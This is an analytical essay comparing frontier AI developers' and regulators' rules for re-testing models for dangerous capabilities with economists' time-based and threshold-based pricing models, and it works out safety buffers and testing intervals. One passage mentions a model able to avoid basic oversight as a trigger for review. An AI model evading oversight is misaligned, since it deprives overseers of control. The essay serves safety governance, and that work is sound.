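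The framework does include some time-based duties. Once a model might be able to avoid basic oversight, Google must assess the remaining risk in "periodic" reviews, although it has not specified how often. Google also reviews the framework at least once a year, but doesn't have to repeat any model's evaluation as part of that review.

### OpenAI's danger levels and its six-month check

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) governed the company's choice of which tests to repeat for GPT-5.6 in August 2026. The policy applies to any new or updated release that could plausibly reach a danger level that OpenAI's existing safeguards don't address. It always covers frontier models that OpenAI plans to release outside the company. It also covers significant changes to how people can use an existing model, such as fine-tuning access, published weights or major new features, if the old assessment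 no longer reasonably applies. Small updates are covered if they bring unexpectedly large gains in capability.

Anthropic's fourfold rule measured how far a model had moved since its last full evaluation, while OpenAI's policy is more concerned with how far the model still is from the next danger level. If OpenAI already treats a model as High in biology and has the matching safeguards in place, an update could make it considerably better at biology without posing a new problem under this policy, provided it stays well short of Critical. A much smaller gain would matter in a model that was just below High. Testing most carefully near the danger levels is sensible because OpenAI's safeguards change there, but it requires a good estimate of how capable the model was before the update.

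OpenAI ordinarily adds no safety measures when it fine-tunes a model that was below the High capability threshold, or makes a smaller or compressed version of one, unless it has reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the policy covers a model when this is unclear.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, every covered model goes through automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations, before release. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that indicates the model may have reached a danger level. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the level, or ask for a "deep dive", which may involve outside experts or laboratory studies. OpenAI adopted this process because it was releasing models more often. It described the deep dives as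 periodic checks on the automated tests but did not say how often they would happen, so the framework is a threshold-based policy with a screening test for each covered release.

The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May, includes a six-month clock. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis of OpenAI's safety work. For each model under the European rules, OpenAI writes a Model Report that sets out its risk assessment results and the safeguards it has adopted. If OpenAI has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds, it commits to carrying out a new risk assessment and updating the report. Further post-training, riskier use of the model or a serious incident could weaken that case.

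In addition, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary in any of the following cases:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the European rules.

This deadline is for a decision, which can be to do nothing. A bakery follows the same kind of combined rule if it reviews its prices every January but prints new labels only if flour has become more expensive. OpenAI's policy allows, but does not require, "lighter-touch" evaluations to find out whether a model's capabilities have changed, either when the company releases an updated model or when it has reason to believe that a model's risks have changed.

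OpenAI also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a model's risks might no longer hold. This could be one of the more useful parts of the framework. If staff write down at launch that a result depends on the model having no access to laboratory tools, for instance, they have a specific reason to test again when someone adds that access, and they don't have to work out months later which assumptions mattered.

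OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger level because it could not rule this out, as it did with Astra. Anthropic made this a general rule in version 2.2 of its policy.

### The European code and two American laws

The six-month period in OpenAI's framework comes from the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The code has separate provisions for testing and reporting.

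Measure 1.2 of the Code requires signatories to run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at suitable trigger points throughout a model's life. Signatories choose these points themselves and can define them by time, training compute, stage of development, the number of people with access or the tools available to the model. They can use a time-based rule, a threshold-based rule or a mixture. If the lighter tests or other evidence raise concerns, the company must look more closely or carry out a full risk assessment. OpenAI's promise that it "may from time to time" run such tests is looser than the Code's requirement.

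Measure 7.6 requires a company to update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been seriously weakened. If the cause is a deliberate change, such as further training, the company must finish both a full risk assessment and the updated report before it releases the changed model, so the duty to report forces new testing. The Code also covers outside developments, such as a new evaluation method, that show an earlier assessment was materially wrong.

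For its most capable models, a company must also send an updated report to the European Commission's AI Office at least every six months. The three exceptions are close to those that OpenAI lists, but the Code's first exception is narrower. It applies only if the model's capabilities, tendencies, and access to tools and systems are all unchanged. A company that had connected a model to powerful new tools could not use this exception, even if it had not changed the weights.

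The exception for an approaching release might apply often, because some companies now release new models every few weeks. A company could skip the six-month update for one model because a better one was about to replace it. The new model would still need its own full assessment before release. But if the old model stayed available, its report could remain out of date unless a material change required an update.

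California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially modified model. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law doesn't specify how much change is substantial, but each large developer must explain in its published framework how it decides. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of the risks from using models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

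California's rule for modified models thus sets a threshold for publication. It does not require a developer to repeat a particular test, although a large developer must follow the evaluation procedures in its own framework. New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to closely match California's law. The act is due to take effect in January 2027 and will require similar reports for new and substantially modified models.

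### The rules side by side

The table separates duties to test from duties to publish. Anthropic's 2025 policy, which is no longer in force, is the only entry with both a numerical threshold and a fixed schedule for full evaluations.

| Who | Clock | Threshold | Who judges | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025, replaced) | Six months of accumulated improvements | Fourfold rise in effective compute | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Test: comprehensive assessment |
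| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Every three to six months | A "significantly more capable" public model, or an internal model with much greater risks | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes the board and the Trust | Publish: Risk Report on the clock, analysis of a single model at the threshold |
| Google, version 3.1 (2026) | None for full evaluations | Material change that could undermine the case for accepting the risks | Google's internal governance bodies | Test: decide whether a new critical capability assessment is necessary |
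| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | None fixed | Plausible chance of reaching a danger level that existing safeguards don't address | Safety Advisory Group in unclear cases | Test: automated evaluations, then a deep dive if the group asks for one |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Decision every six months, with three exceptions | Case for accepting the risks materially weakened | OpenAI | Test and publish: new risk assessment and updated Model Report at the threshold |
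| EU Code, Measure 1.2 | Optional | Trigger points that the company chooses | The company, under the AI Office's supervision | Test: lighter evaluations, with a fuller assessment if they raise concerns |
| EU Code, Measure 7.6 | Six months for the most capable models, with three exceptions | Case for accepting the risks materially weakened | The company, under the AI Office's supervision | Test and report: full assessment and updated Model Report, both before release if the change is deliberate |
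| California, SB 53 | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule, for internal use | New or substantially modified model | The developer, by its own published criteria | Publish: transparency report at or before release; send summaries on internal use to the state |
| New York, RAISE Act (due January 2027) | None for modified models | New or substantially modified model | The developer | Publish: transparency report |

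## Adjustment by schedule or by chance: the Taylor and Calvo models

Several of these rules give a developer three or six months before it must look at a model again. An interval that long is safe only if the model can't change too much in that time. Economists have two standard models of firms that change their prices without regard to the size of the price gap. In John Taylor's model, each firm knows the date of its next change, while in Guillermo Calvo's the date is random. The arithmetic in these models can help a developer work out how large a safety buffer it needs for a given interval, and how much larger the buffer must be if the timing is random.

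### Taylor's fixed-length contracts

Taylor (1980) modeled wages in *Aggregate Dynamics and Staggered Contracts*, and economists later applied the same idea to prices. An employer and its workers agree on a wage that stays fixed for a set number of periods. The contracts overlap. If they all last a year, a quarter of them end every three months and the rest continue at wages chosen earlier.

Taylor assumed that the whole wage change came at the start of a contract. He acknowledged that long union contracts usually spread some of the change over later years, but he thought the assumption fitted most informal arrangements, which seemed to last about a year.

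The two sides choose a new wage by considering the expected demand for labor over the whole contract and what other workers earn. Some of those other wages are already in force, and employers will choose others while the new contract is still running. Taylor weighted each wage by how long its contract overlaps with the new one. If contracts last four quarters, one that starts a quarter before or after the new contract overlaps with it for three quarters, so its wage gets a weight of 3/12. The weight is 2/12 for contracts that start two quarters apart and 1/12 for those three quarters apart. The weights on the past and future contracts add up to one.

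Because each new wage partly follows older ones, a shock can affect wages long after every contract in force at the time has ended. Taylor (2016), in *The Staying Power of Staggered Wage and Price Setting Models in Macroeconomics*, calls this the "contract multiplier" and explains that he designed the model to produce it. Earlier models, in which firms chose prices in advance but could pick a different one for each period, could not reproduce the long-lasting swings in real economies. Taylor's 1980 paper compared the new model with American unemployment from 1954 to 1976. Contracts of three or four quarters produced swings about as persistent as the real ones, while two-quarter contracts produced much less persistent ones. He noted that the result depended partly on the parameter values he had picked.

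AI developers can create a similar chain when they judge one model by comparing it with another. Suppose a developer fully evaluates model A, clears model B because it seems no more capable than A, and clears model C by comparing it with B. If the evaluation of A missed a dangerous skill, the mistake may continue to affect decisions after the developer has withdrawn A, until a new full evaluation breaks the chain.

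Critics of Taylor's model asked why a contract should last two periods rather than, say, one or five. Parker (2019) describes the research that followed in *Dynamic Models with Sticky Prices*, notes for economics students. Longer contracts save on negotiation but leave the wage further from its best level, so economists assumed a fixed cost for each negotiation and looked for the contract length that best balances the two losses. Anthropic faced the same trade-off when it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

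### Calvo's random opportunities

In Calvo's model, published in 1983 in "Staggered Prices in a Utility-Maximizing Framework", a firm can reset its price only when an opportunity arrives at random. The chance of getting one doesn't depend on how wrong the price is or how old it is. Golosov and Lucas (2007), in "Menu Costs and Phillips Curves", point out that firms in this model choose the size of their price changes but not the timing.

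If λ is the chance of an opportunity in each quarter, the chance that a price set today is still in force s quarters later is:

(1 − λ)ˢ

If each price in a Calvo model has a 25 percent chance of changing each quarter, prices last 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4 quarters on average. Prices in a Taylor model with four-quarter contracts have the same average duration, but every one lasts exactly four quarters, while a Calvo price may change after one quarter or last much longer than four.

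| Quarters since the firm set the price | Still unchanged, Calvo (25 percent chance) | Still unchanged, Taylor (four quarters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 100% |
| 2 | 56% | 100% |
| 3 | 42% | 100% |
| 4 | 32% | 0% |
| 8 | 10% | 0% |
| 12 | 3% | 0% |

More than half of the Calvo prices change within three quarters, but a tenth last at least two years, and these long-lived prices raise the average age. Just after a round of price changes, the average price has been in force for three quarters in the Calvo model and for one and a half quarters in the Taylor model, even though firms change prices equally often in both.

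For wages, the evidence favors Taylor's version. In Calvo's model, a wage is as likely to change in the fifth month as in the twelfth. Taylor's survey reports that in France the chance of a wage change jumps four quarters after the last one and is otherwise fairly flat. American data show a sharp peak at twelve months once researchers correct for errors in self-reported wages. In a survey of 17,000 European firms, about 60 percent changed wages once a year.

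### Choosing a price for an uncertain wait

When a firm in Calvo's model gets a chance to change its price, it knows it may have to keep the new price for a long time. If costs rise steadily, the best price for today will be too low in every later quarter. The firm therefore considers all the quarters in which the new price might still apply.

Suppose the firm's loss in any quarter is half the square of the price gap, as in Rognlie's version of the problem. Today's choice affects the loss s quarters from now only if the firm is still stuck with the price then, so the firm multiplies that quarter's loss by the survival chance (1 − λ)ˢ. It also multiplies by βˢ, where β is slightly below 1, because it cares a little less about later quarters. The price that makes the expected total loss as small as possible is a weighted average:

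reset price = Σ βˢ(1 − λ)ˢ p*ₛ ÷ Σ βˢ(1 − λ)ˢ

Here p*ₛ is the price the firm expects to be best s quarters from now, and each sum runs from s = 0 onward. In Parker's simple example, a new price will certainly apply this period, has a 50 percent chance of applying next period and can't last any longer. The weights before scaling are 1 and ½, so the firm gives two-thirds of the weight to this period's best price and one-third to next period's.

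Suppose the bakery's best price for a loaf is $4.00 now and will rise by 4 cents every quarter. In a Calvo model where the bakery has a 25 percent chance of resetting its price each quarter and cares equally about all quarters, it gives 25 percent of the weight to this quarter's best price, 19 percent to the next quarter's, 14 percent to that of the quarter after, and so on. The weighted average is $4.12, which will be the best price three quarters from now. In a Taylor model with four-quarter contracts, the bakery would take a plain average of $4.00, $4.04, $4.08 and $4.12, and charge $4.06. In both models, the bakery accepts a price that is too high at first because it would otherwise be too low for most of the time it was in force. The bakery charges more in the Calvo model because it might be unable to change its price for years.

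### Why economists adopted Calvo's model

Economists adopted Calvo's assumption mainly because it is easy to use in a model of a whole economy, even though no real bakery leaves the timing of its price changes to chance. Parker calls it "very tractable" and considers it reasonably realistic as a first approximation.

Calvo's model is simpler because chance decides which firms reset their prices. If 25 percent reset this quarter, the other 75 percent are a fair sample of all firms, so their average price equals last quarter's average. If that average was $4.00 and the resetting firms choose $4.20, the new average is 0.25 × $4.20 + 0.75 × $4.00 = $4.05. An economist needs only last quarter's average and the new reset price to calculate it. With Taylor's four-quarter contracts, the economist must track four groups of firms that set their prices at different times. If firms instead act when their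 price gap is large, the economist may need to know how the gaps are spread across all firms.

Combining this average with the reset-price formula gives a short equation for inflation, the new Keynesian Phillips curve. In Rognlie's notation it is πₜ = κmcₜ + βEₜπₜ₊₁. Inflation this period, πₜ, depends on firms' inflation-adjusted costs, mcₜ, and on expected inflation next period, Eₜπₜ₊₁. The coefficient κ is larger when firms reset their prices more often. Economists can put this equation directly into a larger model of output and interest rates.

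At a 2023 conference in his honor, Calvo called economists' models "golden cages that prevent you from seeing beyond them" (Liberty Street Economics, *The Credibility of Government Policies*, 2023). His own model became popular because random timing makes it easier to keep track of prices across a whole economy. An AI developer has only a few AI models to keep track of, so it has no reason to let chance decide when to test them.

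### An evaluation calendar is a Taylor rule

A developer that tests every six months knows when the next test will happen, just as a firm in Taylor's model knows when it will next change its price. Taylor's model therefore describes this schedule better than Calvo's, even though Calvo's is widely used. Calvo's model fits a developer that tests when some unrelated event opens a slot, for example when an outside tester finishes another project or a biology expert becomes available.

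Suppose a developer has no fixed test dates, and each model has a one-in-six chance of getting a testing slot each month. The average wait is six months, the same as on a six-month calendar. But about a third of models would still be waiting after six months, and (5/6)¹², or about 11 percent, would go a full year without a test. The developer could still truthfully report an average interval of six months.

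These figures assume that the chance never changes. In practice, an evaluation team would probably move models that had waited a long time up the list, which would make very long waits less common. But a shortage of testers could make them more common if it lasted for months and affected every model at once.

The developer can remove the longest waits by setting a maximum interval. If it tests any model that has gone 12 months without an evaluation, the average wait falls from 6 months to about 5.3, and the developer has to run about 13 percent more evaluations.

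Calvo's model, applied to testing, assumes that the timing of a test is unrelated to the size of the capability gap. That assumption doesn't hold for tests that developers run before a release, since a developer often releases a model because it has become more capable.

### How large a buffer a schedule needs

A firm that adjusts its prices on a schedule allows for the changes it expects before the next adjustment, and an AI developer needs to do the same between tests. If a model tests just below a danger level in January and the next test is in July, that result may not be good enough, because the developer has to allow for six months of progress.

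In the illustrative example from Anthropic's current policy, training compute and algorithmic efficiency both triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At the doubled rate, two normal years' progress happens in one, so effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

If effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, it grows by a factor of G^(T/12) in T months. The table gives the smallest buffer that covers this growth.

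| Time between full evaluations | Growth at 9 times a year | Growth at 81 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 3 times |
| 6 months | 3 times | 9 times |
| 12 months | 9 times | 81 times |

At the normal rate, the sixfold buffer that Anthropic originally promised would last 9.8 months, well beyond the six months between scheduled tests. At the doubled rate, it would last only 4.9 months, because effective compute would grow ninefold between tests. With Anthropic's original three-month interval, the buffer would have been large enough at either rate.

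These numbers describe progress from one model to the next, so they are most useful to a developer that wants to rely on an old evaluation while training new versions. Effective compute leaves out new scaffolds, so the buffer should be larger than the table suggests. A threefold rise in effective compute also doesn't mean a model is three times as dangerous.

A developer on a six-month schedule needs a buffer that allows for the growth expected by the end of the interval, which is 3 times at the normal rate, and preferably something extra for errors in the forecast. The firm's reset formula would give a smaller buffer. It assumes that a price that is too high loses as much profit as one that is equally far too low, so the firm aims for an average of the future best prices. The developer's equivalent would be to allow for the growth expected by the middle of the interval, about 1.7 times,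 and the buffer would then be too small for the last three months. Too small a buffer is a more serious error than too large a one, because missing safeguards could contribute to a biological attack, while unnecessary safeguards cost money and annoy users.

If the timing is random, the buffer has to be much larger. With a one-in-six chance of a test each month, the sixfold buffer would run out after 9.8 months at the normal rate, with about 19 percent of models still waiting for a test. At the doubled rate, it would run out after 4.9 months, with 48 percent still waiting. To cover about 95 percent of waits at the normal rate, the developer would need a buffer of about 22 times, enough for 17 months of growth. A fixed six-month schedule needs a buffer of only 3 times at that rate, for the same average number of evaluations.

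The developer can phase in the allowance instead of applying it all on the first day. Parker describes a model based on work by the economist Stanley Fischer, in which a firm sets prices for two periods in advance but may choose a different price for each. Similarly, a developer could plan to treat its models as steadily more capable until the next test. Suppose it thinks a model would become dangerous at twice the effective compute of the last one tested. At the normal rate, its models would reach that point after about 3.8 months, so it could schedule stronger safeguards for the third month. To plan this way, the developer needs a good idea of where the danger level is.

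### When progress speeds up

The main weakness of both models as guides to testing is that the interval doesn't shorten when change speeds up. Taylor's contracts still last four quarters, and Calvo's firms still have a 25 percent chance of resetting their prices. Parker notes that in the real world a large shock would probably lead firms to change their prices, even if they had changed them recently.

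Firms also seem to shorten their schedules when inflation is higher. According to research cited in Taylor's survey, magazines kept the same price for an average of seven years in the 1950s but only about three years in the 1970s, when inflation was much higher. Wage agreements responded less. American union contracts changed wages more often as inflation rose, but the average time between changes was still more than a year in the 1970s. Swedish wage contracts also became shorter but still averaged at least a year.

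Taylor still considers a constant frequency a good assumption for a given inflation target. That is reasonable when a central bank keeps inflation near 2 percent, but no one keeps AI progress at a target rate. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Although METR did not measure effective compute, its estimate makes the doubled rate a realistic case to plan for.

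A developer could shorten its testing interval whenever its estimate of progress rises. In one later version of Calvo's model, firms that get no chance to reset their prices still raise them automatically by the previous period's inflation rate. Between tests, a developer could likewise raise its assumed level of capability in line with the latest measured rate of progress. Both methods would help with a lasting acceleration if the developer noticed it in time, but not with a sudden jump from one large fine-tune, which the developer would discover only at the next measurement.

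If progress were steady, a schedule could produce the same test dates as a threshold. At the normal rate, effective compute grows fourfold every 7.6 months, so a developer that tests at every fourfold rise would test on the same dates as one that tests every 7.6 months. If the rate doubled, the developer with the threshold would test after 3.8 months, while the one with the schedule would wait 7.6 months, by which time effective compute would have grown sixteenfold.

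## Adjustment past a threshold: the Golosov-Lucas menu-cost model

Firms in the price models have thresholds because changing a price has a fixed cost. A firm can save money by tolerating a small gap between its current price and the price it would prefer, but once it pays the cost it should close the whole gap.

### Why a fixed cost leads to a threshold

Suppose a 5 percent price gap costs the bakery $1 a week in lost profit. The loss grows with the square of the gap, so a 10 percent gap costs $4 a week. New labels cost $30. The bakery expects the price of flour to change again in ten weeks, by so much that today's decision won't matter after that. Over those ten weeks, keeping the old labels would cost $10 with a 5 percent gap and $40 with a 10 percent gap, so the bakery should buy new labels only in the second case. It breaks even at a gap of about 8.7 percent. Economists call the range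 of smaller gaps, where the bakery does nothing, the band of inaction.

If the bakery buys new labels, it should move all the way to the best price. Closing only half of a 10 percent gap would also cost $30, and the bakery would still lose $1 a week.

Danziger (1981), in *On the Optimal Policy of Price Adjustments*, proves this for a firm whose demand and costs both change at random, provided the menu cost is small. A higher menu cost widens the band. More frequent shocks also widen it, since a new price goes out of date sooner, but the firm still changes its price more often.

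Robert Barro published an early model of this kind in 1972. In it, a firm faces demand that fluctuates randomly and decides in advance how far demand must move before it changes its price. In 1977, Eytan Sheshinski and Yoram Weiss modeled a firm facing steady inflation and no uncertainty. The firm sets its price somewhat high, lets inflation erode the price's real value to a chosen floor, and then raises it again. Because inflation is steady, the price changes come at equal intervals.

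Sheshinski and Weiss (1982), in *Optimum Pricing Policy Under Stochastic Inflation*, later let the general price level rise in jumps of random size at random times. Of the early models, this is probably the closest to the capability gap, which also tends to grow in uneven steps and rarely shrinks by itself. A firm's gap can close while it waits if its costs go both up and down, but a developer has less reason to hope for this.

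Andrew Caplin and Daniel Spulber extended the idea from one firm to a whole economy in 1987. To illustrate their result, suppose firms' prices are spread evenly between 0 and 10 percent too low. As each firm's best price gradually rises by 1 percent, a tenth of the firms reach the 10 percent limit and raise their prices by 10 percent. The average price therefore rises by 0.1 × 10 = 1 percent, as much as the best price, even though nine in ten firms have not changed their prices.

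### How the Golosov-Lucas model works

Caplin and Spulber's example was too simple to compare with real prices. *Menu Costs and Phillips Curves* turned the idea into a model that Mikhail Golosov and Robert Lucas could fit to data. It works as follows:

1. Each firm's productivity, or output per hour of work, changes at random and tends to drift back to its average. A firm that becomes more productive has lower costs and would like to charge less.
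2. Wages rise with the amount of money in the economy, which raises every firm's best price. This is general inflation.
3. A firm needs a fixed number of hours of labor to change its price. This is the menu cost.
4. At every moment, the firm compares the value of keeping its present price with the value of having the best new price, minus the menu cost. It waits as long as keeping the old price is worth more.

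A firm with high productivity has a narrower band of inaction. It sells more, so the same percentage gap costs it more profit.

The model needs the firm-level shocks because inflation alone can't explain the price changes in the data. About 22 percent of prices changed each month, and the average increase was 9.5 percent. Inflation averaged about 2.5 percent a year, so on its own it would take almost four years to produce an increase that large.

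### Fitting the model to prices

Golosov and Lucas used price records that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics collected from 1988 to 1997 and Peter Klenow and Oleksiy Kryvtsov assembled for research. The full set has about 80,000 price series. Golosov and Lucas used the series for the New York area, excluding temporary sales, and chose the menu cost and the two numbers describing the productivity shocks so that the model would come close to the data.

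| | New York prices | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prices changing each month | 21.9% | 23.9% |
| Average price increase | 9.5% | 9.7% |
| Standard deviation of new prices | 8.7% | 9.0% |

The menu cost that produced this fit is about 0.5 percent of firms' revenue. This is plausible, since an earlier study of American supermarkets found a cost of 0.7 percent. When Golosov and Lucas cut the menu cost by a fifth, the share of prices changing each month rose to 26.9 percent and the average increase fell to 9.2 percent. When changing prices costs less, firms do it more often and tolerate only smaller gaps between their current prices and the prices they want.

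The close match in the table is weak evidence for the model, since Golosov and Lucas chose the parameter values to produce it. Countries with high inflation provide a better test. Golosov and Lucas ran the model at inflation rates from zero to 20 percent a quarter, at which prices double within a year, and compared the results with studies of Israel, Poland, Mexico and the euro area. They had fitted the model only to American prices from a period of low inflation, but it predicted the share of prices changing each month very well for most of these episodes. A version without firm-level shocks matched the data only at the very highest inflation rates. Calvo's model can't reproduce how this share varies with inflation, because it assumes that the share is constant.

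### Why money has little effect on output

Sticky prices matter to economists because they can allow a change in the money supply to affect production. If people have more money and prices stay the same, they buy more, and firms hire workers to produce the extra goods. The effect ends once prices have caught up.

Golosov and Lucas simulated an unexpected 1.25 percent increase in money. Output rose by less than 1.25 percent and returned to normal by about the middle of the first quarter. They then ran the same economy with Calvo's rule, giving each firm a 23 percent chance of changing its price each month, which is about how often firms changed prices in the menu-cost version. Output rose much more and took much longer to return to normal. When they added a feature that makes the effects of money last longer in both versions, the effect still took five times as long to fade under Calvo's rule.

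Golosov and Lucas also ran the menu-cost model with inflation varying as much as it did in the United States. Changes in the money supply then accounted for less than a tenth of the fluctuations in output.

Gertler and Leahy (2008), in *A Phillips Curve with an Ss Foundation*, accept that thresholds make prices more flexible but dispute how much. Golosov and Lucas left out how one firm's best price depends on what other firms charge. A firm that wants to stay close to competitors that haven't yet moved makes a smaller change when it adjusts. A threshold model that includes this dependence can be about as sticky as a time-based one. The objection matters a great deal for a central bank but much less for evaluations, because the firms with the largest gaps are still the most likely to adjust.

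### The selection effect

Golosov and Lucas's two simulations gave such different results because different firms changed their prices in each. Under a threshold rule, those who act tend to be those with the largest gaps, which is called the selection effect.

Suppose firms' prices range evenly from 10 percent too low to 10 percent too high, and every firm's best price then rises by 1 percent. If a random 10 percent of firms adjust, some raise their prices and others cut them, for an average increase of 1 percent. The general price level therefore initially rises by only 0.1 percent.

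Under a threshold of 10 percent, the same rise pushes about an additional 5 percent of firms past the limit, since it covers one point of a range 20 points wide. Each of these firms raises its price by about 10.5 percent, so the price level rises by about 0.5 percent. That is five times as much as in the earlier case, even though half as many firms have changed their prices.

The numbers are only illustrative. In practice, fewer firms would be close to the limit, because a firm that reaches it resets its price and returns to the middle of the range. The example also leaves out firms that were about to cut their prices and no longer need to. Including them would raise the price level further. Golosov and Lucas's simulation accounts for both effects, and its prices still catch up much faster than under Calvo's rule.

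This effect is hard to see in price records if researchers look mainly at how many prices change. Klenow and Kryvtsov had attributed 88 to 96 percent of the variation in American inflation to a "time-dependent" part, because the share of prices changing each month was fairly stable. Golosov and Lucas applied the same method to simulated prices from their own model, in which a threshold triggers every change, and still got a time-dependent share of 85 percent. A steady number of price changes is therefore poor evidence that firms follow a schedule. Similarly, an outsider who saw a developer run about the same number of evaluations every quarter could not tell whether it was following a schedule or a threshold.

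### What a threshold would do for evaluations

A threshold rule would direct full evaluations to the models that have changed most. Suppose a developer has twenty model versions in use, with capability gaps spread evenly from 0 to 10 on some scale, and can run only two full evaluations. Two versions chosen at random would have an average gap of 5, and the two with the largest gaps would average about 9.5. If expected harm grows with the square of the gap, as the firm's loss does, evaluating the two with the largest gaps would address about 2.7 times as much expected harm as evaluating two at random.

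A calendar would do better than a random choice, because it selects the versions with the oldest results. A threshold improves on the calendar mainly when some versions change much more than others, for example when one gets a large fine-tune.

Because of the selection effect, a developer using a threshold rule re-tests models with unusually large gaps, so the results exaggerate how much its models have changed in general. An old result is also less worrying than it would be under a random rule, since the model has presumably stayed inside the band. If repeat evaluations keep finding almost nothing new, the threshold may be too low, or the measure behind it may be a poor guide to the gap. OpenAI's repeat biology tests found almost nothing new in August 2026, but one such result is too few to tell.

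Under a threshold rule, faster progress doesn't always lead to proportionally more evaluations. In the Golosov-Lucas model at low inflation, most price changes come from shocks to individual firms, so a little more inflation adds few price changes. Similarly, a developer whose evaluations are mostly triggered by large fine-tunes would see only a modest increase in evaluations if elicitation began to improve twice as fast.

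The extra tests may all come at once. Sheshinski and Weiss point out that if all firms have the same band, a large enough shock will make them all change their prices together, and they will keep doing so afterwards. A developer's models often share the same base and tools, so one much better scaffold could push many of them past the threshold in the same week. A team that can test only two at a time would then need to rank them. The size of the estimated gap is a sensible start, but a model close to a danger level should come before one that has a larger gap but is still far from that level.

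### Two assumptions that matter for evaluations

In most of these models, firms always know their price gap at no cost. Danziger assumes that the firm knows the profit it would make at every possible price. Sheshinski and Weiss assume that it sees changes in the general price level instantly. Golosov and Lucas's firms know their own productivity and the current wage, which is all they need to work out their best price. Gertler and Leahy's firms are a little closer to the developer's situation, since they know when a shock has hit but must pay a small cost to learn its size.

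A developer has to apply its threshold to a proxy for the gap, so the selection effect depends on how well the proxy tracks the gap. If the proxy is a general benchmark, the developer could fail to select a model fine-tuned on virology, even if that model had the largest capability gap.

The pricing models also assume that a price change costs the same each time, whereas a full evaluation tends to cost most near a danger level. That higher cost alone would widen the band and allow the largest gaps in the most dangerous models, but the harm from a missed capability is also greatest there. In the Golosov-Lucas model, firms that sell more have a narrower band because mistakes cost them more. For the same reason, a developer should usually accept a smaller gap in a model that is close to a danger level or has many users, even if testing it is expensive.

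Some evaluations can also share costs. Golosov and Lucas discuss work by Virgiliu Midrigan, who found more small price changes in supermarket data than their model could explain. He suggested that a shop pays one menu cost for a whole group of goods, so when it corrects a price that is far off, it also corrects others that are only slightly off. Similarly, a developer that has already hired virologists and built a secure test environment for one model may be able to test a closely related model for little more, even if the second model hasn't reached the threshold.

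### Between a random rule and a fixed threshold

Under a strict threshold of 10 percent, a firm never changes its price at a gap of 9.9 percent and always does at 10.1 percent. Several economists have proposed a more gradual rule, in which a firm becomes more likely to change its price as the change becomes more valuable.

*State-Dependent Pricing and the Dynamics of Business Cycles* (Dotsey, King and Wolman, 1997) lets the menu cost vary at random between firms and from one period to the next. A firm with a low cost may therefore correct a small gap, while one with a high cost may leave a larger gap alone. In the main example, with inflation at 5 percent a year, a price lasts almost two years on average, but the chance that a firm changes it in the first quarter is only 0.5 percent. The chance rises as inflation makes the price more outdated. Eventually the gap is so large that even the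 highest possible cost is worth paying, and every firm that still has the old price changes it. The model therefore has a maximum interval between price changes, which depends on the menu costs and is shorter when inflation is higher.

Dotsey and colleagues wanted to explain why firms make small price changes and also why they change prices more often when inflation is high. Calvo's model allows small changes but can't explain the higher frequency, while a fixed menu cost explains the frequency but has trouble with small changes. A random menu cost can account for both. If the cost is always either zero or infinite, the chance of a price change no longer depends on the gap between the current and desired price, and the model becomes a time-based one.

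Costain and Nakov (2011), in *Distributional dynamics under smoothly state-dependent pricing*, put the whole range of rules into one formula. If L is the value that a firm loses by keeping its old price, its chance of changing the price in a given month is:

λ(L) = λ̄ ÷ [λ̄ + (1 − λ̄)(α/L)^ξ]

Here α is a reference level for the loss, and λ̄ is the chance of a change when the loss equals α. The exponent ξ determines how strongly the chance depends on the loss. If ξ is zero, the chance is λ̄ whatever the loss, which is Calvo's rule. As ξ grows without limit, the chance jumps from zero to 100 percent at α, as with a fixed menu cost. The table shows the monthly chance of a price change when λ̄ is 11 percent.

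| ξ | Loss is a tenth of α | Loss is ten times α |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Calvo) | 11% | 11% |
| 0.23 (best fit to price data) | 7% | 17% |
| 1 | 1% | 55% |
| No limit (fixed menu cost) | 0% | 100% |

The version of Costain and Nakov's model that best fits American retail prices is much closer to Calvo's rule than to a fixed threshold. A quarter of the price changes in the data were smaller than 5 percent. In the fitted version, 26 percent of changes were that small, while a fixed menu cost produced none. The selection effect is also weaker in the fitted version, where it accounts for about a third of inflation's response to a change in the money supply, compared with most of it under a fixed menu cost. Changes in the money supply therefore have large effects on output again, close to those in Calvo's model.

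Costain and Nakov offer two explanations for the gradual rule. The menu cost may vary, as in the model by Dotsey and colleagues, or firms may make mistakes, with costly ones less likely. In *Information-Constrained State-Dependent Pricing*, Woodford (2008) gets the same two extremes by varying the cost of information. Firms follow a strict threshold if information is free, and their behavior approaches Calvo's rule as its cost grows without limit.

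Both of Costain and Nakov's explanations could apply to AI developers. The cost of an evaluation depends on whether experts are available that month, and staff may misjudge how much a model has changed.

The low value of ξ describes how shops behave and is no guide to how developers should behave. If a developer had a 17 percent chance each month of testing a model that had changed greatly, the average wait would be almost six months, and about one such model in ten would still be untested after a year. A shop can tolerate a few wrong prices for that long. A numerical threshold would give a developer less discretion to wait, and a maximum interval between tests would ensure that models were tested even when staff had missed their changes.

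## What price records show about the two kinds of rule

A shop's price records show when each price changed but not how far it was from the best price, so it is hard to tell from them whether firms follow schedules or thresholds. Some economists have looked for indirect signs in the pattern of price changes. Others have estimated the gap from firms' costs or competitors' prices, and researchers in Britain have asked firms directly.

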